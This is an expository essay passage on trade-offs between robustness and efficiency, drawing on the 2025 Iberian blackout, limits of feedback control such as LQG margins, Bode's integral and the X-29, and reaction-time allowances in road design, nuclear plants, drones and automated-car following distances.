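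Even researchers who fit power laws disagree about the exponent. Estimates collected in *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) correspond to exponents of about 0.5 to 1.2 for fires and about 0.35 to 1.3 for blackouts. *Re-inventing Willis* also objects that the theory has to assume two power laws to produce a third.

The argument about brittleness still holds despite these objections, because it follows from how an optimiser distributes limited protection, as in the three strips of woodland, and doesn't depend on the exact sizes of the fires. Carlson and Doyle themselves called the power laws the least consequential feature of such systems. They gave the power grid as an example, because its many connections and protective relays make it robust to most disturbances but can turn a small fault into a very large failure.

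### The Iberian blackout

Grid operators plan for failures with the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The grid needs spare capacity everywhere to meet this rule, but the rule covers only one failure at a time.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The blackout was the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years and, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the first caused by excessive voltage.

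Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it in one area raises the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, while generators with suitable settings and devices called shunt reactors absorb it.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. Around midday, power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators followed an agreed French and Spanish procedure that calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage by reducing the load on the lines. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Staff had to switch these by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the rest of the collapse took 24 seconds.

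| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

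Each group of generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further, and protection systems then disconnected more generators. Automatic systems in both countries began cutting off customers. This defence suits a shortage of generation, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This is true if one counts the generators that were lost, but they did not fail independently. The first loss, of 355 megawatts, was less than the output of a single large power station. Rising voltage then caused the later losses, so it was a common cause, like the shared power line in the pumping station.

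### What the expert panel found

The panel found no single root cause. Several weaknesses combined, and most of them concerned voltage control.

Spain's 400-kilovolt grid could occasionally run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with a limit of 420 in Portugal. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* notes that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. The margin at the top of the permitted range was at most 5 kilovolts, or about 1 per cent. The panel also found that many generators had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

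Many solar and wind plants could not respond to the voltage because they kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose such a plant absorbs 1 unit of reactive power for every 10 megawatts it generates. If its output drops from 100 megawatts to 50, it absorbs 5 units instead of 10, even if the voltage is already too high.

Conventional power stations were supposed to control voltage, but some did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. They had to follow their target at least 75 per cent of the time, but the rules set no standard for response speed and no financial penalty for falling short. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time measure of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators supplied.

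The blackout started an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Critics suspected a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. However, UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have lost step with Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". Renewable plants contributed because of how they were set to operate, which engineers can change. The panel's recommendations include better voltage control by generators, revised protection settings and defence plans that can deal with fast voltage changes. It considers the necessary technology already available.

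### The cost of reinforced operation

Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has run the grid more cautiously, under what it calls reinforced operation. It keeps more gas-fired power stations running to help control the voltage, even when other plants could supply the electricity more cheaply. This is a price of robustness paid in daily running costs, and estimates of it vary widely:

- In July 2026, the power industry and the employers' association CEOE put the extra cost at €2,680 million, according to Economía Digital's *El sector eléctrico y CEOE critican un sobrecoste de 2.680 millones* (2026).
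- In early September, El Español's *La 'operación reforzada' de Redeia encarece 3.570 millones la factura* (2026) put the addition to electricity bills at €3,570 million.
- Later that month, El Español's *Las eléctricas rechazan el tope al gas* (2026) reported extra spending of more than €1,000 million.

These totals may cover different periods and different costs, so the best estimate ranges from somewhat over €1 billion to about €3.6 billion. Part of the expense reflects the price of gas, which by September 2026 had reached its highest level in Europe since 2022. Wind and solar producers lost a further €120 million, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026).

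Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, gives a much smaller figure of €38.7 million, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). It covers only the cost of restoring supply after the blackout, so it isn't comparable with the other figures.

The long-run cost of robustness could be lower than these figures. Spain runs gas-fired power stations to control voltage with the equipment and rules it already has. If solar and wind plants adjusted their reactive power automatically and shunt reactors switched on automatically, Spain could probably get the same protection with less gas. A designer makes a similar saving by changing a product's layout to remove a trade-off.

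Companies and officials still disagree about who should pay for reinforced operation. The Spanish government asked the regulator, the CNMC, to change how it allocates the cost, but a year later the CNMC had made no progress on passing it to consumers, according to El Español's *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026). Portugal already passes on part of the cost through grid charges. The Spanish utilities argue that reinforced operation has no legal basis.

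Responsibility for the blackout itself is also disputed. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 identified operational errors and poor foresight in managing voltage, and Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, read it as implicating Red Eléctrica. But the minister who presented the report said that some generators had disconnected before the voltage passed the legal threshold. The expert panel attributed the blackout to a combination of the operator, the power stations and the rules, and left the national authorities to decide who was liable.

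In October 2026 the CNMC reprimanded Red Eléctrica for coordination failures in the blackout, as Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026) reported. News emerged two weeks later that the CNMC had also cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 per cent. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) attributed the cut to forecasting errors and a sharp rise in the operator's use of gas to keep the grid stable.

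## Feedback control and the cost of delay

Engineers choose safety margins and spare parts before anything goes wrong. A feedback controller instead repeatedly measures what a system is doing and corrects it, so nobody has to forecast the disturbance. A thermostat brings a room back to the right temperature whether a cold night or an open window cooled it. But every correction arrives late and relies on a slightly inaccurate measurement, which limits what any controller can do.

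### How feedback can make things worse

Suppose the pumping station has to keep the water in a basin at a target level. Every minute a controller reads the error and changes the level by a fraction k of it, towards the target. If the reading is up to date, k = 1 removes the whole error in one step. If the reading is a minute old, the error follows the rule

next error = current error − k × previous error.

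The table shows what happens after a sudden inflow leaves the water 10 centimetres too high (invented figures).

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with k = 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Error with k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Error with k = 1.5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 |

With k = 1 the controller keeps pumping to remove excess water that is already gone, so the level swings up and down forever. With k = 1.5 the swings grow, which engineers call instability. The late corrections cause this instability, since the basin is stable without them. With this delay the error dies away only if k is below 1, whereas any k below 2 would work without the delay.

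A strong correction also turns more of the sensor's error into real error in the water level. If a wave makes the reading 4 centimetres too high, a controller with k = 1 needlessly lowers the water by 4 centimetres, while one with k = 0.25 lowers it by only 1. But the gentler controller takes longer to remove a real error.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a standard way to choose the strength of each correction. The engineer supplies a linear model of the system, a description of the random noise, and a cost function that adds up squared errors and squared effort. LQG then gives the controller with the lowest average cost, which is the nominal optimum if the model is right. In this controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state of the system by combining noisy measurements with the model's predictions, and a regulator calculates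 the correction from that estimate.

Engineers measure a controller's tolerance of model error by its gain and phase margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the real system can respond more strongly than the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. The regulator alone, given exact measurements of the whole state, always has a gain margin of at least 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

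John Doyle, who later helped originate highly optimised tolerance, showed that no stability margin is guaranteed once the Kalman filter is added. "There are none" is the entire abstract of his paper, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978).

Doyle proved this with a small example that has two state variables, one control and one measurement. If q is the weight on errors and σ the strength of the noise, the loop becomes unstable when the control acts more strongly than the model predicts by a fraction greater than

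1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

"Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" gives an example in which a control loop designed to be optimal becomes unstable when the actual gain slightly exceeds the gain in the model. An excess of 5.6 per cent is enough when q, the weight on state errors, and σ, the intensity of the process noise, are both 1, and about 0.01 per cent is enough when both are 10,000. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each correction, so if that prediction is wrong, the regulator responds to an incorrect estimate of the system's state.

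Many LQG controllers do have good margins. Doyle's result means that optimality doesn't guarantee them, so an engineer has to check each design.

### Designing for the worst disturbance

H-infinity control is based on the worst case instead of the average. If a disturbance enters the system as a sine wave, the system responds with a wave of the same frequency, and the size of the response divided by the size of the disturbance is the amplification at that frequency. The H-infinity norm is the highest amplification at any frequency, and an H-infinity controller makes it as small as possible.

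Limiting how much the control loop amplifies disturbances also protects against model error. A model error acts as an unexpected push that depends on the system's own motion. Suppose the loop amplifies a push by at most 4, and the error returns at most a fifth of the resulting motion as a new push. Each new push is then at most four fifths as large as the last, so the pushes die away.

H-infinity controllers often sacrifice a great deal of nominal performance for this protection. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines what determines the loss by studying controllers that lie between LQG and H-infinity. As in adversarial training in machine learning, the controller faces an adversary, in addition to random noise. The adversary chooses the most harmful disturbance, subject to a penalty of γ² per unit of the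 disturbance's energy. When the penalty is high, the adversary's disturbances are small and the controller behaves almost like the nominal LQG controller.

For controllers that can measure the whole state, Lee and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the loss of nominal performance. Both bounds shrink roughly as 1/γ⁴ when γ is large. The upper bound is lower for systems with good controllability, meaning that the controls can easily move every part of the state.

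Their equations are simple enough to solve by hand for a single water level that drifts at random, with a penalty equal to squared error plus squared effort (the figures are again invented).

| Effect of one unit of effort | Lowest average cost | Price of robustness, γ² = 8 | Price of robustness, γ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the level 1 unit | 1.62 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Moves the level half a unit | 2.56 | 12.6% | No controller can do it |

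Halving the pump's effect makes the percentage performance loss for the same protection 18 times as large. In the last case, cancelling a steady push of 1 unit takes 2 units of effort, which carry a penalty of 4. This equals the opponent's penalty for the push, so the opponent never loses by pushing harder. A town in this position would do better to buy a stronger pump than a more sophisticated controller.

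Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for observability, how well the measurements reveal the state. In simulations of a simple two-variable system, poor controllability and poor observability together made the trade-off worse. Their formulas are more useful for showing such trends than for predicting the loss, since in one example the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high.

### Balancing a stick

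Some limits apply to every controller, whatever its design. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) explains these limits with a task readers can try at home, balancing a stick upright on one hand by watching it and moving the hand. The paper models this as an upside-down pendulum on a cart that moves along a line.

If nobody corrects it, a small tilt grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time. For a light stick of effective length l, with g the acceleration of gravity,

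p ≈ √(g/l).

The effective length is two thirds of the actual length. A shorter stick has a larger p and falls faster, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom.

The eye's measurement contains noise, and the hand responds to it after a reaction time τ. Leong and Doyle prove that if the person watches the stick at or above its effective length, the worst-case amplification of this noise is at least

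e^(τp).

This is also the factor by which a tilt grows before the first correction based on it can take effect.

The proof treats the amplification as a function T(s) of a complex number s. Setting s = iω gives the amplification at frequency ω. Any controller that keeps the stick up must make T(p) = 1. The delay contributes a factor e^(−τs) to T. This factor equals e^(−τp) at s = p, so the rest of T must equal e^(τp) there. By the maximum modulus principle, a function of this kind can't be larger at p than its largest size over all frequencies. The delay factor has size 1 at every frequency, so the amplification is at least e^(τp) at some frequency.

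Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person using vision.

| Effective length | Delay | p, per second | Lowest possible worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.3 s | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 m | 0.3 s | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 m | 0.15 s | 6.3 | 2.6 |

A person who reacted twice as fast could balance a stick a quarter as long with the same worst-case amplification. Leong and Doyle describe this as a trade-off between robustness and efficiency, where a short stick represents an efficient design. If there were no delay and the person watched the right part of the stick, the bound on amplification would be 1 for every length.

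Looking too low makes the task much harder. At some points on the stick, the hand's sideways movement and the tilt can cancel, so the point seems to stand still while the stick swings. If the person looks at height l₀, below l, the bound is multiplied by

(p + q)/|p − q|, with q = √(g/(l − l₀)).

For a stick with an effective length of 1 metre, looking halfway up multiplies the bound by 5.8, from 2.6 to about 15. A stick half as long, watched at its effective length, has a bound of only 3.8. A person can feel the difference by wearing a cap that hides the top of the stick from peripheral vision.

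Leong and Doyle call their model grossly oversimplified, and they check it against everyday experience and earlier experiments instead of new measurements. But the predicted trends are easy to confirm, and because the model gives a lower bound on the difficulty of balancing, real balancing can only be harder.

Lee and colleagues simulated the same task with a camera that tracked a point 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 metres up a 1-metre pole. Although the only disturbance was a small random force, their robust controller still did much better than the LQG one at all three heights, and its advantage grew as that point moved lower. LQG was optimal for a linear model, but a real pole doesn't behave quite linearly. The nominal conditions therefore never quite held, and robustness improved performance.

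### Bode's integral

Feedback can't reduce disturbances at every frequency. Let S(ω) be the size of the error at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its size without. Where S is below 1 the controller helps, and where it is above 1 the controller makes things worse. Hendrik Bode found that

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards,

for any stable system under a stable controller, as long as neither can respond to arbitrarily high frequencies. If the system has an unstable tilt growing like e^(pt), the total is πp instead of zero.

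In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) urged control engineers to take this result as seriously as other fields take their fundamental limits. The published version (Stein, 2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt from one place to another but can't get rid of any. Others call the result the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

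Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second (about 1.6 cycles per second). This contributes 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, to the integral. The total must be 0, so higher frequencies must contribute +23. If the controller can spread that evenly between 10 and 40 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances there by e^(23/30), or about 2.2. If the system is also unstable with p = 6, the total must be 18.8 instead, and the amplification rises to about 4.

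Stein uses "available bandwidth" for the frequency up to which engineers can rely on the system's response. It is always finite, because parts bend, motors lag and computers take samples only so often. The designer therefore has to fit the amplification below that frequency. In theory it could be spread thinly over an endless range of higher frequencies, but Stein argues that this would require the system to respond in a precisely known way at those frequencies.

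The trade is still often worthwhile. If most disturbances are slow, as rising water usually is, a controller can suppress them while amplifying fast ones, which seldom occur. This leaves the system vulnerable to unexpected disturbances at the frequencies the controller amplifies.

### The X-29

Some aircraft designers accept instability because it improves performance. In a conventional aircraft, lift acts behind the centre of gravity. This keeps the aircraft stable, but the tail has to push down to keep it balanced. That push cancels some of the wings' lift, and the tail adds weight. When lift acts further forward, the aircraft wastes less of it and can respond to commands more quickly. Stein describes these gains but doesn't measure them.

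Grumman's X-29 research aircraft had forward-swept wings and a pair of small control wings near the front. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. This made it far more unstable at subsonic speeds, where lift acts further forward. At worst, p was about 6 per second, so an uncorrected change in pitch doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. Several technical experts wrote letters advising against flying it, according to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015).

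Using Bode's integral, Stein estimated the lowest possible peak of S as

e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ),

where Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the aircraft needs good control and Ωₐ is the available bandwidth. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is about 1.7. The best phase margin Stein could obtain with a controller of this shape was 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Several design teams had argued heatedly about why none of them could meet it. The aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the specification.

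It then completed 374 test flights without incident. But if the controller had failed, the pilot would have had to eject or die, so the aircraft carried three digital control channels, with three simpler analogue ones as backup.

Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked Stein's analysis for NASA using detailed models of the X-29. Stein's figure of 40 for the available bandwidth was about right. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate, but Grauer found that it came mainly from the actuators that move the control surfaces and from the control law. The part of the control law that anticipates changes in pitch had raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40. Available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, although Stein had treated it as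 fixed by the hardware.

The peak of S also exceeded Stein's estimate in some conditions, reaching 2.7 in one model at Mach 0.9. Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, an aircraft designed for a quieter sonic boom. The X-59 is only about half as unstable as the X-29, but its airframe starts to flex at about half the frequency, so the control problem is not much easier. Grauer concludes that the integral gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set a design's margins.

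The Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, shows that such calculations can miss the effect of limits on how fast control surfaces move. Two Gripens crashed, in February 1989 and August 1993, after oscillations that their controllers failed to stop. Control surfaces keep up with small commands but fall behind large ones, which in effect reduces the available bandwidth when the aircraft most needs it. The X-29 was similarly brittle in Stein's simulation, where slightly larger commands turned a normal response into rapid divergence. Saab redesigned the Gripen's control laws after each accident, and the second redesign succeeded.

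### Changing the system instead of the controller

All these limits apply to a given machine with given sensors and delays. Leong and Doyle note that engineers who find a limit unacceptable have to redesign the system. They could use a longer stick or move weight forward in an aircraft, and give up some efficiency. They could also measure a more informative point, as a person does by looking higher up the stick. A more accurate sensor helps too. The bound restricts how much the loop amplifies noise, so halving the sensor's noise halves the error for the same amplification.

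Faster sensing helps most when the system is very unstable. Cutting the delay from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds lowers the bound from 2.6 to 1.9 for the 1-metre stick and from 6.5 to 3.5 for the 0.25-metre one.

Leong and Doyle suggest a demonstration of what a faster sensor can do. If you shake a hand in front of your face while keeping your head still, the hand looks blurred. If you instead keep the hand still and shake your head at the same rate, the hand looks much sharper. The same muscles move your eyes in both cases. When the hand moves, your eyes follow it using vision, which is slow. When your head moves, a fast reflex driven by the balance organs in the inner ear keeps your gaze steady.

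### Relaxing the requirements

Nobody can redesign an aircraft in the middle of a gust. If the disturbance is too severe for any controller to meet every requirement, something has to give. Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, propose that engineers decide in advance how a controller should make that choice. For each disturbance ξ, the controller may miss its requirements by an amount s(ξ), at a cost h(s). The method chooses its actions z to

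minimise J(z) + average of h(s(ξ)), with requirement violations of at most s(ξ),

where J is the ordinary cost of control. It relaxes a requirement until any further relaxation would add as much to the violation cost as it saved in control. If h grows with the square of the violation, the method relaxes a requirement more when it is hard to meet and when the disturbance is unlikely.

In their comparison, a robust controller is designed only to meet the requirements, while a resilient one is also designed to limit how far it misses them. They illustrate this with a shepherd who can watch only 90 per cent of a field and would like to stay near home. The robust plan is allowed to fail 20 per cent of the time, so it moves the shepherd just far enough to meet that target. The resilient plan moves the shepherd to the middle of the field, which is a longer walk but means that a sheep out of view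 is never far away. The info-gap theory described earlier has the same weakness as the robust plan, since it treats small and large failures alike.

Chamon and colleagues also simulated a small drone that had to fly down a corridor and push aside a box of unknown weight. The robust plan reached its target only when the box was light. The resilient controller exceeded its thrust limit to push a medium box almost all the way, and stopped short when the box was heavy. In another simulation, gusts would have blown the drone into a wall if it had kept to its limits. A controller that recalculated its plan at every step exceeded the thrust limit to stay clear of the wall, but this carried the drone out of the safe zone on the other side.

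The resilient controller also broke its thrust limit when no disturbance forced it to, because the benefit of extra speed at the start outweighed the penalty. If an engineer sets the penalty too low, the controller will routinely exceed its limits. The method works only for requirements that can be relaxed. Chamon and colleagues accept that if the thrust limit is the most the motors can deliver, the robust plan is the only practical one. They describe a mixed version that holds critical requirements fixed and relaxes the rest, but leave solving it efficiently to later work.

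## Planning for the time it takes to react

Delay can make a feedback loop unstable, but it also matters when a single response is enough. A driver who sees a fallen tree across the road has to brake only once, but must brake early enough to stop before reaching it. Engineers therefore assume a realistic reaction time and set other limits to allow for it, such as a maximum speed for a car, a minimum distance from the car in front or the range of conditions in which a plant may run.

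### Stopping within sight

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v, the driver takes time t to react, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate a. The car covers a distance vt before the brakes act. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/2a.

If the driver can see only d metres ahead, the highest safe speed is the positive solution of this equation for v:

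v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

The table shows the result for braking at 6 m/s².

| Sight distance | Safe speed with t = 1.5 s | Safe speed with t = 0.2 s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.2 m/s | 9.8 m/s | 90% |
| 50 m | 17.1 m/s | 23.3 m/s | 36% |
| 200 m | 40.8 m/s | 47.8 m/s | 17% |

Most protection against surprise reduces nominal performance, but a faster reaction increases it here, because the car can safely go faster on a clear road. The gain is largest where the driver can't see far. If the driver can see 50 metres ahead, even a car that reacted instantly could safely go no faster than 24.5 m/s. Only better brakes or a longer view would raise that limit.

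Using the whole gain for speed makes the car brittle. If it travels at 23.3 m/s because its computer normally reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the computer once takes 1.5 seconds, the car covers 35 of the 50 metres before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s.

### Two and a half seconds on the road

Road designers use the same equation to decide how far ahead drivers must be able to see. TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road design manual, gives it in feet and miles per hour, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. US designers usually assume a braking deceleration of 3.4 m/s². With these values, a car at 100 km/h travels 69 metres before braking and 113 metres while braking, so the driver must be able to see about 183 metres ahead.

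Measurements of drivers support both figures. A National Academies review describes field studies by Fambro and colleagues with more than 50 drivers and 3,000 braking manoeuvres, some of them unexpected, on test tracks and open roads. The 90th percentile of reaction time was 2.5 seconds and the 10th percentile of deceleration was 3.4 m/s², so about one driver in ten reacts more slowly and one in ten brakes more gently. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes 2.5 seconds as longer than the 90th-percentile reaction time.

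Most drivers react much faster than the standard assumes. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports an average response to an unexpected object of about 1.1 seconds, which would shorten the stop at 100 km/h by 39 metres. The standard is also cautious because it combines a slow reaction with gentle braking, just as the box in robust optimisation allows all the worst cases to occur together. If the two were independent, only about one driver in a hundred would both react more slowly and brake more gently than the standard assumes.

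Longer sight distances require gentler hilltops and wider clearings on bends. Fambro and colleagues found that American sight distances and hill curves were longer than those in most other countries. Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance*, call the assumed values conservative and point out that the data date from the late 1990s. Brakes have improved since then, but phones now distract drivers.

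The 2.5 seconds covers only a driver who sees an obstacle and brakes. Drivers need far longer to work out a confusing junction. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), the standard US guide, allows 14.0 to 14.5 seconds for a change of speed, path or direction on an urban road. A car at 100 km/h covers about 390 metres in 14 seconds.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

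Nuclear regulators allow operators much more time. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant's safety systems to work for about 30 minutes without human help. Automatic systems must handle faults that develop faster than that, and they need enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to last until the operators can take over.

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, explains how to apply the rule. Suppose an alarm sounds 1 minute into a fault, and the operators need 12 minutes to diagnose it and 10 to carry out the response. They would probably finish by minute 23. But in the plant's safety case, the designer can't assume that they will start the response before minute 31, and so must show that the plant stays safe until at least minute 41. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the designer has to allow 40 minutes before the response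 starts instead of 30.

ONR admits that the 30 minutes doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Such an analysis would give a different answer for every event and plant. The regulator chose a fixed period to make designers install large enough automatic systems. It reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, many alarms are sounding and they don't yet understand what is happening.

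The rule lets operators act sooner to start a safety system or try to repair one that has failed, but they must not be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, and the right response is always to stop.

Other regulators also use 30 minutes, with small differences. Western Europe's association of nuclear regulators counts from the start of the fault, while ONR counts from the moment the operators learn of it. If the alarm sounds ten minutes after the fault starts, the European version leaves the operators only 20 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

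An older edition of the American standard also set minimum times that a design had to allow before engineers could count on operators to act. According to GlobalSpec's summary, engineers were not to use these times to determine how long operators actually take. Both these times and the road figure leave a margin, but only the road figure estimates how long people take to react, so only it can be checked directly against measurements of them.

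### How much a drone gains from faster sensing

In *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019), Davide Falanga, Suseong Kim and Davide Scaramuzza worked out how much a faster sensor helps a drone avoid obstacles. Their drone flies towards a fixed obstacle and can dodge sideways but can't slow down. It detects the obstacle at range R, responds after a delay t, and then has to move sideways by a distance r with an acceleration of at most a.

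The drone speeds up over the first half of the sideways distance and brakes over the second. Each half takes √(r/a) seconds, because ½a × (r/a) = r/2. The drone must complete the move before it reaches the obstacle, so its highest safe speed is

v = R / (t + 2√(r/a)).

In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) applied this formula to three kinds of camera, assuming a range of 2 metres, a sideways move of 0.8 metres and an acceleration of 10 m/s². The last column below repeats the calculation for 200 m/s².

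| Sensor | Delay | Safe speed, a = 10 m/s² | Safe speed, a = 200 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single camera | 26 ms | 3.38 m/s | 13.1 m/s |
| Stereo camera | 17 ms | 3.43 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| Event camera | 7 ms | 3.49 m/s | 15.0 m/s |

Each pixel in an event camera signals a change in brightness as soon as it happens, rather than waiting for the next whole picture. This cuts the delay by almost three quarters, but it raises the safe speed of the less agile drone by only 3 per cent, because the dodge takes 0.57 seconds. For the very agile drone, the gain is 14 per cent. Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019) gives a similar figure from the original analysis, about 12 per cent for a drone whose thrust is 20 times its weight, and adds that no drone that powerful existed. Doubling the sensor's range doubles the safe speed of any drone.

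The formula leaves out the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds that time to the delay, so the choice of camera matters even less.

### Dodging thrown objects

Faster sensing helps more when the obstacle is also moving and comes into view late. In *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020) cut the whole delay from sensing to command to 3.5 milliseconds. The University of Zurich reports that their drone dodged more than 90 per cent of balls thrown at it from 3 metres away at 10 m/s.

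The ball arrives in 0.3 seconds. An earlier system, *EVDodgeNet* (2019), used a neural network to interpret the event camera's signals and had a delay of about 60 milliseconds, a fifth of the time available. At the same acceleration, a drone that starts moving after 3.5 milliseconds gets about 50 per cent further before the ball arrives than one that starts after 60. According to VentureBeat's *AI helps drones dodge fast moving objects*, EVDodgeNet succeeded in 70 to 86 per cent of more than 200 trials, depending on the object. But its objects started more than 5 metres away and the two systems used different drones, so the success rates don't show how much of the improvement came from the shorter delay.

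A fast sensor is of little use if the software processing its data is slow. In *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* (2024), a drone avoided fixed obstacles using only an event camera, but the neural network's processing time was orders of magnitude longer than the sensor's delay. The drone did better at 5 m/s than at 1 m/s because faster movement produced more changes for the camera to detect.

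Mandaokar and Rinner used radar, which measures an object's speed directly and works in darkness and smoke. Their system took about 75 milliseconds from first detecting an object to commanding a dodge, far longer than the 3.5 milliseconds of the event-camera system. It still avoided the ball in all 39 untethered outdoor tests, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. Processing a radar frame took only about 14 of the 75 milliseconds, and tracking the object before deciding to dodge typically took the other 61. The dodge itself took 330 milliseconds. Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that safe speed depends mainly on how far away the drone can detect an object, how well it estimates the object's speed and how nimble it is.

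### How close an automated car may follow

A driver following another car doesn't need to leave room for a complete stop, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turned this into a rule for automated cars, one of a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

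The rule assumes the worst within stated limits. The car in front, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes as hard as a car can, at a rate B. The car behind, at speed u, spends its response time t still accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The safe gap is the difference between their stopping distances:

ut + ½at² + (u + at)²/2b − w²/2B.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. By then its speed has risen to u + at, so the braking term uses that speed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to show that this rule prevents collisions between cars in a lane and is optimal, meaning that any shorter gap would lead to a crash in the worst case.

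The proof holds for any parameters, so someone still has to choose them, and the choice determines how much traffic a road can carry. The parameters in the table are invented. Both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The last column assumes that all cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the required gap.

| Response time | Braking assumed for the rear car | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
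|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 16 m | 4,300 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 30 m | 2,570 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 58 m | 1,420 |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 99 m | 870 |

If designers assume that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the one in front, the gap has to grow by about as much as it would for an extra second of response time. A manufacturer that wants shorter gaps may therefore gain as much by proving that its cars can brake harder than that as by installing a faster computer.

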